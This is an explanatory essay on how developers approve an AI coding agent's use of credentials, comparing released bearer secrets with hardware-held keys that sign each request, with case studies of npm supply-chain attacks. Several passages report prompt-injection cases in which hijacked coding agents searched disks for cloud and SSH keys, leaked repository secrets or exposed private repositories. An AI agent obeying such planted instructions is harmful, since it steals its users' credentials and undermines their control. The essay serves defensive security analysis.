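# Approving the release of a secret versus approving each use of a key

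## Two kinds of approval for an agent's credentials

A credential is data that a person or program presents to a computer system to show that it may do something there. Passwords are the most familiar kind. Software developers also use cryptographic keys and API tokens, which are long random strings that let one program log in to another without anyone typing. An AI agent that publishes packages or manages servers needs such credentials too, and the person it works for may want to give approval before it uses them.

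Current tools offer that approval in two forms, which feel nearly the same to the user. In one, the user touches a fingerprint sensor and a password manager gives the agent a secret that the agent can reuse. In the other, the user touches the same sensor and a chip in the computer signs one piece of data with a key that stays in the chip, so the agent gets only that signature.

### How a coding agent comes to hold a developer's authority

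A coding agent joins a language model to a program, called a harness, that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading files, editing them and running shell commands. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all work this way. The developer usually starts the agent from an ordinary terminal or editor, and the operating system then lets it open any file that the developer's account can open. The agent also receives a copy of the terminal's environment variables, the named text values in which many developers keep tokens, and by default it passes copies to the programs it starts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Amazon cloud keys and OpenAI API keys among the values that reach these programs because the harness does not remove them.

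Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has power because of where it runs rather than because someone granted it for the task at hand. The same paper connects it to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the "confused deputy", a program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep the two apart. A coding agent's two masters are the developer and whoever wrote the last file or tool description it retrieved.

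Anthropic documents how far this authority reaches in its product Claude Code. Claude Code has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands, but it stays off until the developer turns it on. Even then, a command can read nearly the whole disk. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives as examples the Amazon cloud credentials file and the directory of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to remote machines. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one. Hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the agent, as installed, can reach authentication keys on users' computers. A developer can have Claude Code ask before it runs most commands, but interactive terminal sessions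 now start in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions instead.

A developer can give an agent some of its authority without noticing. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a session on a remote machine that regained access to GitHub each time the developer reconnected with the VS Code editor. The access came through the editor's git credential helper, which is separate from any SSH keys the developer had forwarded.

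An agent's environment consists of the processes, environment variables, files and model context that the agent and the programs it starts can read. The agent can copy any credential that is there in readable form.

### Bearer secrets, signatures and presence checks

An API token is a bearer secret. The IETF's *RFC 6750*, the internet standard on using such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that gives everyone who has it the same powers, without requiring them to prove they hold a cryptographic key. The service looks up the token it receives and acts on the request, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether the owner or a thief sent it.

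A private key works differently, because its owner can prove they have it without sending it. A signature scheme generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. Signing a message *m* with *sk* produces a signature *s*. Verification takes *pk*, *m* and *s* and returns yes or no. The scheme is secure if nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a valid signature for a message the owner never signed, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. A service that checks signatures (security standards call it the relying party) therefore needs only *pk*, which can't be used to sign. To log someone in, the service sends a challenge, which is a fresh random value, and asks for a signature on it as proof of possession of the private key.

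None of that helps if the private key is stored in an ordinary file. A thief who copies the file can sign anything with the key, so in practice it is as exposed as a token. Even a private key in Apple's keychain, the encrypted store on its devices, is briefly in system memory as plain text when a program uses it, according to Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave*. The Secure Enclave, a key manager isolated from the main processor, avoids this by creating the key itself and giving programs only the results of operations with it. Such a key is called non-exportable because the hardware will use it but will not output it in a form usable elsewhere.

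A presence check is any test that a person is at the device, such as a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. If it also establishes which person, it counts as user verification. Vendors use these terms inconsistently. Apple's `userPresence` setting amounts to user verification because, as *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID* explains, it requires biometrics or the device passcode. Makers of security keys use "user presence" for a touch by anyone. When a finger touches the sensor of a Mac, the Secure Enclave compares it with the stored fingerprints and returns a pass or a fail. The two kinds of approval differ in what the system does after a pass.

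### Publishing a release

Suppose the maintainer of a software library asks a coding agent to publish version 2.0. Two steps need a credential. First, the final commit (a recorded change in git, the version-control system) should be signed so that users can check where it came from. Second, uploading the package to a public registry requires an API token.

To make the commit, the agent runs git, which requests a signature over the commit's data: identifiers that specify the contents and history of the files, plus the author and the message. The developer's signing key is stored in the Secure Enclave and set to require a fingerprint. A prompt appears, the developer touches the sensor, and the Enclave computes the signature without releasing the key. Git then writes the signature, which is valid only for that commit, into the commit.

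The token is stored in 1Password, a password manager, and the agent runs the upload command through 1Password's command-line tool. When prompted, the developer touches the fingerprint sensor, and the tool puts the token in an environment variable of the upload program. NSHipster's *1Password CLI* demonstrates this step with a small program that reads a password from its environment and prints it. The program stops with an error about missing variables when run alone, but prints the full password when run through 1Password's tool and approved with a fingerprint. 1Password describes the same process for ngrok, a networking tool that receives its token as an environment variable when it starts, so the token is not stored on the computer's disk. This is safer than keeping the token in a plain file, but the program still receives the whole token.

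So approving the commit releases a signature, while approving the upload releases the credential itself, which can be passed on from the upload program and keeps working until it expires or the developer revokes it. Little on the screen shows this difference. On a Mac, 1Password requests authorisation through the operating system's default biometric prompt, which names the account and the program requesting access, such as the terminal, but not the token.

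*Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* (2026) reports that such prompts are clear enough with one command in one terminal, but meaningless with many agents running in parallel. To address this, it introduces Agent Secret, a macOS tool that sits on top of 1Password and displays the command, the working directory, the agent's stated reason and the exact secrets requested. The user can then make a much better-informed decision, but an approved command still receives the real values, so the same secrets leave the store as before.

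### Whether the value can leave, and whether a person must act

People often conflate two separate properties when they say that a fingerprint "protects" a credential. The first is whether the secret value can leave the store in a form that works elsewhere. The second is whether a person must act each time a program uses the credential. All four combinations of these properties exist.

| | No person need act | A person must act each time |
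|---|---|---|
| **The value can leave** | An API token in a file | A keychain password behind Touch ID |
| **The value cannot leave** | A TPM key usable without a prompt | A FIDO security key that needs a touch |

GitHub's command-line tool, for example, can keep its token in a configuration file in the developer's home directory. Any program running under the developer's account can read that file at any time, without anything appearing on the screen.

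Protecting a keychain password with Touch ID adds human approval, because the keychain releases the password only after a fingerprint matches. The program then receives the password itself, and Apple's sample code retrieves it as readable text.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in most Windows PCs that can hold non-exportable keys, which programs can use but not copy. If the owner sets up such a key without a PIN or a prompt, programs running under the owner's account can sign with it any number of times while the machine is on. A FIDO security key, a small device that implements the FIDO Alliance's login standards, also keeps its private key inside, but it is usually configured to sign only after someone touches it.

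The two properties are independent, and Apple's programming interface lets a programmer set them separately for the same chip. One flag makes an Enclave key available for signing, and a second, optional flag requires Touch ID or Face ID for each use. Without the optional flag, the key belongs in the bottom left of the table instead of the bottom right. It is no easier to steal, but a program can use it while the developer is away.

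The same fingerprint sensor can be used to approve either the release of a secret or each use of a key. A store that hands out a password can observe only the reading of it. The keychain can require a fingerprint at every read, but a program that has read the password once can use it many times without involving the keychain again. This kind of check is a retrieval gate, which must pass before the store hands over a secret in readable form. Hardware that keeps the key has to take part in every signature, so a check placed there, called a per-use gate, can apply to each operation.

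Some arrangements fall between the rows. ssh-agent is a background program that holds a developer's unlocked SSH keys and signs with them on request. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* explains that a coding agent inherits the address of ssh-agent's socket and can obtain signatures through it without seeing the key. The key cannot leave through the socket, but it usually also exists as a file in the home directory, which other programs under the same account can copy. The arrangement stops an agent from leaking the key by accident but does much less against code that searches for it. It belongs fully in the bottom row only when the key is held in hardware.

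### The attackers considered

The comparison depends on two attackers. The first uses prompt injection, which means planting text with instructions that the agent reads and follows. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists places in a software project where such text can appear: the README, instruction files that the agent loads automatically, downloadable "skill" files, and comments in the source code.

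Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, measured how often this works. They loaded a poisoned rule file into Cursor or GitHub Copilot, gave the assistant a normal task on one of five real codebases, and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 attack texts, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The hijacked assistants searched the disk for Amazon credentials and SSH keys. One started at the root directory, then narrowed its search to the developer's home directory because the first search was slow.

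The percentages come from tools and models of 2025 and may not hold for current ones. Liu and colleagues identify a cause that is harder to patch: the developer's instructions and a stranger's text reach the model in one undivided stream. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that better detection can lower the risk but not remove it, and recommends, among other things, that agents hold no long-lived secrets.

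The second attacker is malicious code that runs under the developer's account, such as an install script in a package that the developer or the agent has downloaded. It does not need to mislead the model, and a permission system that checks the agent's commands may not check what the script does once it runs. File permissions do not stop it either. On Linux, Claude Code stores its own keys and tokens in a file with access mode 0600, which only the developer's account can read. This keeps out other users of the machine, but not the install script, because it runs under that same account.

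Such code can also use an approval that the developer gave for something else. On macOS and Linux, 1Password's authorisation covers one account in one terminal window and its sub-shells. It expires after ten minutes without use, and after twelve hours in any case. Until then, a script in the same terminal should be able to fetch other secrets from that account without a new prompt. A developer may well face both attackers at once. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 agent skills by the security company Snyk, in which 91% of the confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

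This comparison excludes attackers who control the operating system's kernel. Code in the kernel can read the memory of ordinary programs and alter what appears on the screen, so it could show the developer one request and pass a different one to the chip. 1Password similarly accepts the risk that a program with administrator privileges may get round its authorisation while the app is unlocked. It also accepts the risk that macOS applications with accessibility permissions, which let one program operate another's windows, may be able to circumvent the prompt. Those applications, however, can run under the developer's own account without controlling the kernel.

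## What happens after an approved secret is released

After the developer in the release example touches the fingerprint sensor, 1Password decrypts the registry token and passes it to the upload program. The copy in the vault is as safe as before, but there is now a second copy in the memory of an ordinary program, and 1Password is not involved in anything that happens to that copy.

### Where the copies go

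The upload program has to read the token, but other programs can read it too. On Linux, the kernel provides a file for each running process that lists the environment variables the process started with, and any program under the same account can normally open it. A malicious install script running in another window could take the token without contacting the password manager. No prompt would appear, because the operating system checks only which account the script runs under and has no record that the token came from a vault with a fingerprint rule.

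Child processes also get the token because they inherit the upload program's environment variables, and publishing usually starts several of them. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, the publish command first runs any scripts that the package's configuration lists for that stage. These often include a build step, which may load plugins written by strangers. All of these programs get the token, although only the upload needs it. Each reads it from its own memory without contacting the vault, so 1Password has no chance to ask for a fingerprint.

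Some programs that receive the secret write it to disk. A login command may save the token in a configuration file to make the next run easier, and a debug log may record the request header that contained it. Programs the developer installs months later can read these files, and so can anyone who obtains a backup or repository that includes them.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) shows how widely secrets get copied on a single machine. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, re-scanned the data that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 had stolen from 6,943 machines in late 2025 and found 33,185 different secrets. Each secret that still worked appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. GitGuardian considers its figures conservative because the worm did not search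 agents' memory folders or editor caches.

Developers connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the setup guides for popular MCP servers often tell them to paste an API key into a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. Over the full year, 3.2% of public commits that Claude Code co-authored contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, but the two rates were about equal by December.

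The token can also end up in the model's context, the text it receives as input. When an agent runs a command, the harness passes the output back to the model. If the upload fails and the error message repeats the request header, the token becomes part of the conversation. The harness then sends it to the model's provider with each later turn and usually saves it in a transcript on disk. *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, warns that values in the context can leak into conversation history, logs and later tool calls.

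An attacker can use prompt injection to collect a token without running any code on the machine, by planting text that gets the agent to repeat the token somewhere public. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on build servers, which test and publish software automatically. The agents leaked the repositories' secrets through the site that hosted the code.

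### Three ways to narrow the release

Running 1Password's tool directly already stops a background program from reading a locked vault unnoticed. In a 2026 *Feature request* on 1Password's forum, one customer had stopped relying on the prompt because it shows so little about what an agent is requesting, and used an SSH key signature as the human approval step instead. In a separate *Feature request*, a user asked for a way to turn off the approval window, the period after a presence check when further uses need no new check. For a credential needed a few times a month, the user called such a window "a small version of the standing access I am trying to avoid".

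Some setups remove the prompt. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, often runs on unattended machines. Its documentation recommends a 1Password service account, whose token the user saves in a text file in the home directory. The agent can then fetch secrets without the desktop app. The token is itself a bearer secret, so anyone who copies the file can read everything the account can read.

Agent Secret has a more detailed prompt and also narrows what one approval covers. The project's configuration holds only references to secrets, which look like file paths and are useless without access to the vault. To publish, the agent asks Agent Secret to run one exact command with one named reference. If the developer approves, Agent Secret puts the value into the environment of that command only, so approving use of the registry token doesn't also open the rest of the vault. *Making 1Password accessible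 to coding agents* describes another benefit, mostly unrelated to theft. The prompt is sometimes the first sign that an agent has made a mistake, and the developer can stop it by refusing.

Agent Secret's *Your agents ask for secrets. You approve exactly what they get* says that a reusable approval covers repeated runs only with the same command, directory, references and account, and only for a limited time and number of uses. In the site's example, which gives an agent a token for the hosting company Cloudflare, the time limit is ten minutes. After that, Agent Secret requires a new approval before it releases the token again, but Cloudflare will still accept the copy already released.

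The developer should also trust some parts of the prompt more than others. Agent Secret runs the command itself, so the command on the screen is the one that will start. But the agent writes the reason, so a hijacked agent can give a false one. For this reason, 1Password's own integration with Claude treats every field of an agent's request as an untrusted claim. Even an accurate command may reveal little. "Publish this package" looks the same whether or not the agent has just edited the build script that will run first and inherit the token. Agent Secret lists this among its limits: it "won't sandbox a malicious approved child process".

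Amazon's approach is meant to keep secrets out of the model's context. An agent with access to an Amazon cloud account can request a secret from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for credentials, and receive it as readable text. AWS offers a plugin to prevent this. The plugin's hook inspects the agent's tool calls and blocks direct requests for secret values. The agent can instead write a command with a placeholder where the secret belongs and run it through the plugin's wrapper, asm-exec, which fetches the value, inserts it into the command's arguments and starts the command.

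This is a useful guard against accidents, but AWS calls it "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". A command that prints its arguments or includes them in an error message would put the value back into the conversation unless something else filters the output. The hook checks only what the agent does, so an install script that finds the developer's Amazon credentials can request the same secret directly from Secrets Manager. Passing secrets as arguments also exposes them to other users' accounts, which on a typical Linux machine can list the arguments of running programs. The wrapper fetches the value with whatever Amazon credentials are available, without any person taking part.

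| | What the developer sees first | Where the value goes |
|---|---|---|
| **1Password's command-line tool** | The account and the program asking | The program's environment, or its output |
| **Agent Secret** | The command, directory, reason and secrets | The environment of the approved command |
| **asm-exec** | Nothing | The arguments of the command |

All three tools give the receiving command a complete copy of the token, which it can send anywhere and reuse. Ganesan notes that a secret kept out of the model's context is still a bearer secret, usable by anyone who holds it. A broker is a separate process that makes the request itself and never hands over the token, but none of the three tools works this way.

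### The s1ngularity theft

In late August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped the victims respond, the attacker had first obtained the npm token the Nx team used to publish its packages. The malicious versions searched each machine for environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name and uploaded the stolen data there, so the attacker didn't need to rent a server to collect it.

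GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories the malware created, and about half of the secrets still worked. Wiz reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public. Each lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the repository.

If the malware found the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it also started that coding agent with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. Of the 366 machines where GitGuardian could see an attempt, only 95 produced the list, and some agents refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware collected with the agents' help. Most of the damage came from reading environment variables and requesting tokens from installed tools.

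The attacker used the tokens again two days after the first theft, logging in as victims whose GitHub tokens still worked and making their private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. A token stolen from one laptop exposed the work of whole organisations. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, of which 11,168 worked.

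### The Shai-Hulud worms

The next attack automated the use of stolen tokens. On 15 September 2025, malicious versions of more than 100 npm packages appeared, with an install script that stole secrets. When the script found an npm token, it published infected versions of every package the token's owner could publish, and those versions infected more machines. Wiz judges in *Shai-Hulud* (2025) that this worm grew directly out of the s1ngularity theft.

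A second version followed in November. GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud 2* counted 754 infected packages within about two days, and Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* later put the number of compromised machines at over 12,000. Most were build servers, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) estimates that only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. If a victim had no GitHub token, the worm searched GitHub for an earlier victim's data, took that victim's token from it, and uploaded the new victim's secrets under the earlier victim's account.

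Trust Wallet, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, was one of the victims. Its stolen secrets included a GitHub token with administrator rights and the credentials for updating its browser extension in Google's Chrome Web Store. A month later, a malicious update to that extension led to thefts of about $7 million. Wiz quotes the company as having "high confidence" that the two events were probably related.

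A new wave of the campaign began on 4 August 2026 and reached 2,225 versions of software components, according to Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026). It again used stolen publishing rights to spread.

These attacks are good evidence of what a thief can do with a bearer secret, but they do not test retrieval gates. The analyses do not report how many stolen tokens came from a vault with a fingerprint check, and many were in files and environment variables. If a developer had kept the npm token in 1Password and released it only to the upload command, the malware would have had much less to find during an ordinary install. The fingerprint check would not have helped if the malicious code was running in the build step of the release itself, which is when a build system such as Nx runs.

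### How long a stolen token keeps working

A stolen copy of a secret works until the service stops accepting it, even if the file it came from is deleted. GitHub quickly removed the public s1ngularity repositories, but Wiz found almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still valid more than 24 hours later. A day and a half after that, almost 80% still worked. The share then fell to about 5% because GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk.

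Most services do not step in like this, and their customers are slow to revoke leaked secrets themselves. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also retested secrets from earlier years that had worked when it first found them. Of those from 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian's summary page gives 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The comparison is rough because each year covers a different group of secrets, but it suggests that most owners who do not revoke a leaked secret in the first year do not revoke it later either.

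GitGuardian blames this on the same copying that spreads secrets. By the time a credential leaks, it may be in build systems, container images and several repositories, so replacing it risks breaking something. Other victims do not know they have anything to replace. When Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations about s1ngularity, the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it.

After the Shai-Hulud 2.0 outbreak, whether a stolen secret still worked depended largely on who had issued it. By 28 December, a little over a month later, Wiz found that over 95% of the stolen GitHub tokens and over 90% of the npm tokens no longer worked. Only about half of the long-lived cloud credentials had stopped working, and more than 200 keys for AI services were still valid. Sonatype advises victims to remove the malware before revoking credentials, since it could otherwise steal the replacements.

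### Short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens

Many security engineers would say the real mistake is using a long-lived token. A registry could instead issue a token that expires after fifteen minutes and works for only one package. Nobody then has to remember to revoke it, and a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it.

There is strong evidence that expiry works against this kind of theft. Wiz examined up to 400,000 different secrets that the scanning tool inside Shai-Hulud 2.0 had collected. The tool had confirmed about 2.5% of them, and more than half of those were JSON Web Tokens with short lifetimes. A week after the outbreak, only 25 of these tokens still worked, while over 60% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid.

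Limiting a token's scope also helps. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy the contents of private repositories into public view. The agent's token covered every repository its user could access. A token for the public repository alone would not have let the agent read the private ones.

But neither measure helps much if the attacker's code is running when the token is issued. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries. TanStack published through GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, where a release does not need a stored npm token. Instead, the build server receives a short-lived token that proves which project's workflow is running, and npm exchanges it for permission to publish. According to Akamai, the attacker planted code in a cache that the release workflow used. Eight hours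 later, a maintainer merged a legitimate change, which started the workflow and ran the attacker's code. The code read the short-lived token from the build server's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages were published in six minutes. There was no long-lived npm token to steal. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that the malware went out "under a trusted identity", so the registry treated it as TanStack's own release. The maintainer had approved a code change shortly before, but nobody approved the 84 uploads.

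Limiting a token's scope has a similar weakness. In the release example, the upload requires at least permission to publish a new version of one library. With that permission alone, an attacker can send malware to everyone who uses the library. Restricting the token to this library therefore protects only the developer's other libraries.

The developer could require a fingerprint each time the registry issues a short-lived token. The developer would then approve access more often, but any program with a copy of the token could still make as many requests as the registry accepts until the token expires. To require a person's approval for every upload, the registry would have to issue a token that works once, for one version with exactly the contents the developer approved. Such a token would do much the same job as a signature on a single request.

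## What one approved signature allows

Suppose the package registry in the release example accepted signatures instead of an API token. The developer would register a public key with it once and keep the matching private key in the laptop's chip. To publish version 2.0, the agent would need a signature for that particular upload.

### Challenge and response

The upload could work like this:

1. The agent asks to upload a package. The registry generates a random challenge *c* and sends it back.
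2. A program on the laptop joins *c* to a hash of the package, a short value that in practice no other package will share. The result is the message *m*.
3. The developer touches the fingerprint sensor, and the chip uses the private key *sk* to compute a signature *s* on *m*.
4. The agent sends the package and *s* to the registry.
5. The registry rebuilds *m* from the challenge it issued and the package it received, then checks *s* with the public key *pk*. If the check passes, it publishes the package and crosses *c* off its list of open challenges.

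NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online identity, describe the same exchange for logins, where there is a challenge to sign but no package. They require the challenge to be at least 64 bits long and either random or unique over the lifetime of the device holding the key.

Someone who recorded all this traffic would have *c*, *m* and *s*, but the next upload will have a different challenge and so need a different signature.

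### Why old signatures do not help

Approving each use of a key would be useless if an attacker could work out a new signature from old ones. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) set the standard that signature schemes still have to meet. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest assume an attacker who can get the real signer to sign messages of the attacker's choice and can see each signature before choosing the next message. They compare the signer to a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document on demand. A developer who approves every request from a hijacked agent is in a similar position.

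The definition takes the form of a game. The attacker receives *pk* and may ask for signatures on *q* messages, one after another. Call the set of those messages *Q*. At the end the attacker must produce a message *m′* and a signature *s′*, and wins if the signature is valid and *m′* is not in *Q*. The message can be complete nonsense, which is why cryptographers call this an existential forgery. A scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack if every efficient attacker almost always loses. In symbols close to those of Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of course notes:

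Pr[ Verify(*pk*, *m′*, *s′*) = 1 and *m′* ∉ *Q* ] = negl(λ)

λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and "negl" is a negligible function, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. *The Joint Signature and Encryption Revisited* (2016) states the same requirement with concrete limits: no attacker who runs for time *t* and collects *q* signatures succeeds with probability above ε.

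An API token fails this test as soon as the attacker has seen one request that contains it.

Keeping a private key inside a chip is not enough to pass the test either. In Michael Rabin's 1979 signature scheme, the public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a signature on a message is a square root of it modulo *n*. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who picks a random *x* and asks for a signature on *x*² mod *n*. The signer returns a square root *y*, and about half the time *y* is neither *x* nor −*x*. In that case, the greatest common divisor of *x* + *y* and *n* is one of the secret primes. If a chip used this scheme, an attacker could get its key after one or two approved signatures, without opening the chip.

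RSA in its original form has a milder weakness, because the product of two signatures is a valid signature on the product of the two messages. Take a toy key with *n* = 33 and a secret exponent of 7. The signature on 2 is 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, and the signature on 3 is 3⁷ mod 33 = 9. Multiplying the signatures gives 29 × 9 mod 33 = 30, which is the correct signature on 6, so two approvals have produced three signed messages. Modern RSA signatures avoid this by hashing and padding the message before signing.

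Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging a signature in their scheme is as hard as solving a problem such as factoring large numbers, even for an attacker who chooses what gets signed. Today's chips use different schemes that rest on other assumptions, but the designers of those schemes aim to meet the same definition of security.

### Counting the requests

The definition limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the developer gives *q* approvals and the chip produces one signature for each. The attacker then has signatures on at most *q* different messages. To get *q* + 1 different messages accepted, the attacker would have to forge a signature on at least one message that the chip never signed. So *q* approvals allow at most *q* requests, except with probability at most ε.

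In a login, there is also a tiny chance that the service issues a challenge that the attacker already has a signature for. If challenges are random 64-bit values and the attacker has *q* old signatures, the chance for each new challenge is at most *q*/2⁶⁴. For twelve signatures, that is less than one in a billion billion.

A thief who copies a bearer secret can make about *r* × *T* requests, where *r* is the number of requests the service accepts per second and *T* is the number of seconds the secret works after the theft. This total does not depend on the number of approvals, because one approval is enough to release the secret.

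The limit of *q* depends on conditions outside the mathematics. The hardware must keep the key from leaving and prevent any program from bypassing the presence check. Each approval must produce only one signature, and the service must reject any signature it has already accepted.

NIST calls part of this "authentication intent", meaning the person must respond explicitly to each request. The device that holds the key must establish this intent itself. NIST's stated aim is to make it harder for malware on the computer to use the key without the owner's knowledge. A face scan does not always count, because a phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. In such cases NIST also requires a tap or a button press.

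The following figures assume an attacker who is active from 09:00 until 17:00, which is 28,800 seconds.

| What the attacker can use | Calculation | Most requests |
|---|---|---|
| **A copied token, once a second** | 1 × 28,800 | 28,800 |
| **A key in a chip with no presence check, once a second** | 1 × 28,800 | 28,800 |
| **One five-minute approval window, ten signatures a second** | 10 × 300 | 3,000 |
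| **Twelve approvals of single signatures** | 12 × 1 | 12 |

The first two rows are equal because a non-exportable key limits where an attacker can sign, but not how often. The thief with the token can use it from anywhere, and loses access at 17:00 only because someone revokes the token then. GitGuardian's retests showed that many leaked secrets keep working for years. The attacker who uses the chip needs code running on the developer's laptop, and loses access when the developer removes that code or switches the laptop off.

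An approval window is a much weaker limit than approval of each signature, because the attacker's request rate makes no difference when every signature needs its own approval. If the developer opens twelve windows during the day, the attacker can get 36,000 signatures at ten a second. A copied token used at the same rate would allow 288,000 requests, so the windows reduce the total only by a factor of eight.

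The attacker gets twelve signatures only if all twelve approvals go to malicious requests, and the developer must be at the sensor for each one. If npm had required a separately approved signature for each malicious TanStack version, the attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve 84 times. If one approval had instead stayed valid for five minutes, it would have covered most of the six-minute attack.

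These numbers count opportunities to do damage without measuring how much damage each could do. One malicious version of a popular library can do more harm than thousands of requests that only read public data, and the mathematics does not prevent the developer from approving it.

### Replay

Unforgeability does not prevent an attacker from sending a genuine signature a second time. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly do not count this as forgery, comparing it to passing around an authentic handwritten signature. The service therefore needs its own defence against replay.

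NIST calls a login replay-resistant if it is impractical for an attacker to log in by recording an earlier login message and sending it again. Passwords don't meet this definition because the user sends the same value every time. One-time codes, such as the six digits from a phone app, do because NIST requires the service to accept each code only once.

For signatures, the quality of the defence depends on where the challenge comes from. Langley (2024), in a discussion of WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with a signature, ranked four options:

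- A random challenge from the server is best.
- If the challenge is a timestamp that the server has encrypted, an attacker can replay the signature until the server no longer accepts that time.
- If the user's own device supplies the timestamp, an attacker with brief access can also prepare signatures that will become valid later.
- A fixed challenge "degrades to being a bearer token, like a password".

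The formulas give the same ranking. Suppose a service accepts any signature less than a minute old and does not record which ones it has already accepted. At one request a second, an attacker can use each signature about 60 times, so twelve approvals allow about 720 requests instead of twelve. With a fixed challenge, a signature works until the service stops accepting the key, and the limit is *r* × *T* again.

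A service benefits from a random challenge only if it tracks the challenges it has issued. Lundberg considers the server's memory the easiest and least error-prone place to do this. The server can instead store the challenge and an expiry time in a signed record on the user's device. This saves memory, but an expiry time alone does not show whether someone has already used the challenge, so replay remains possible until the challenge expires.

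WebAuthn requires challenges to be random. Tolf questioned this, arguing that if the only aim is to prevent replay, a simple counter should be enough because it never repeats a challenge. Duboucher (2023) answered that an attacker who can guess a challenge can obtain the response in advance and use it later, which he called a "pre-play" attack. In the release example, malware that knew the registry's next twelve challenges could collect twelve signatures today. The count would still be twelve, but the attacker could use the signatures next month, long after the developer had cleaned the laptop.

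A fresh challenge for every request can mean an extra round trip to the server, which slows programs that make many requests. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues that ties access tokens to a private key, uses single-use identifiers and timestamps instead. For each request, the program signs a new proof containing a random identifier and its creation time. The server accepts a proof only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, and can store the identifiers it has seen during that time to reject repeats. If several machines answer at the same address without sharing their records, this check may not be feasible, and an attacker might be able to use the same proof once on each machine.

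The program sets the creation time of a DPoP proof, so DPoP has the weakness Langley describes for timestamps from the user's device. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, where the employee can use them without the key and avoid the bank's audit controls. In that case, a proof shows the server only that the sender has the proof, not the key. This could be serious when combined with an approval window, because malware could make 3,000 proofs in five minutes and date them across the following month.

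DPoP's optional remedy is a nonce, a value from the server that the program cannot predict and must include in each proof. Several proofs can share a nonce as long as the server still rejects repeated identifiers. The server can change the nonce to make all older proofs useless, including any an attacker has stored. Malware can still request new proofs while it runs on the machine.

A git commit has no challenge and mostly does not need one, because copying its signature only reproduces the same commit, which the developer did approve. But someone who controls the repository could still present an old signed commit as the latest version, because the signature does not show that there is no newer commit.

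### Counting messages, not signatures

The limit of *q* is on the number of different messages because some schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers, and anyone can replace the second number with its negative, modulo a public constant, to get another valid signature. This requires neither the private key nor a second approval. *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* notes that this property has caused many problems in Bitcoin.

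The altered signature does not violate the definition of unforgeability above, because the message is not new. ECDSA does not meet a stricter definition, strong unforgeability, which also rules out new signatures on messages the signer has already signed.

This affects what a service should store to detect replays. If the registry kept a list of accepted signatures and rejected only those that matched, an attacker could alter an approved signature and get the same upload accepted again. Marking each challenge as used prevents this, because the altered signature still belongs to a challenge that is no longer open.

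### What the operation outputs

Hardware keys can do more than sign, and a fingerprint check may protect much less when the key performs another operation. The kind of gate a product provides depends on whether someone with a copy of the operation's output could use it again without the key.

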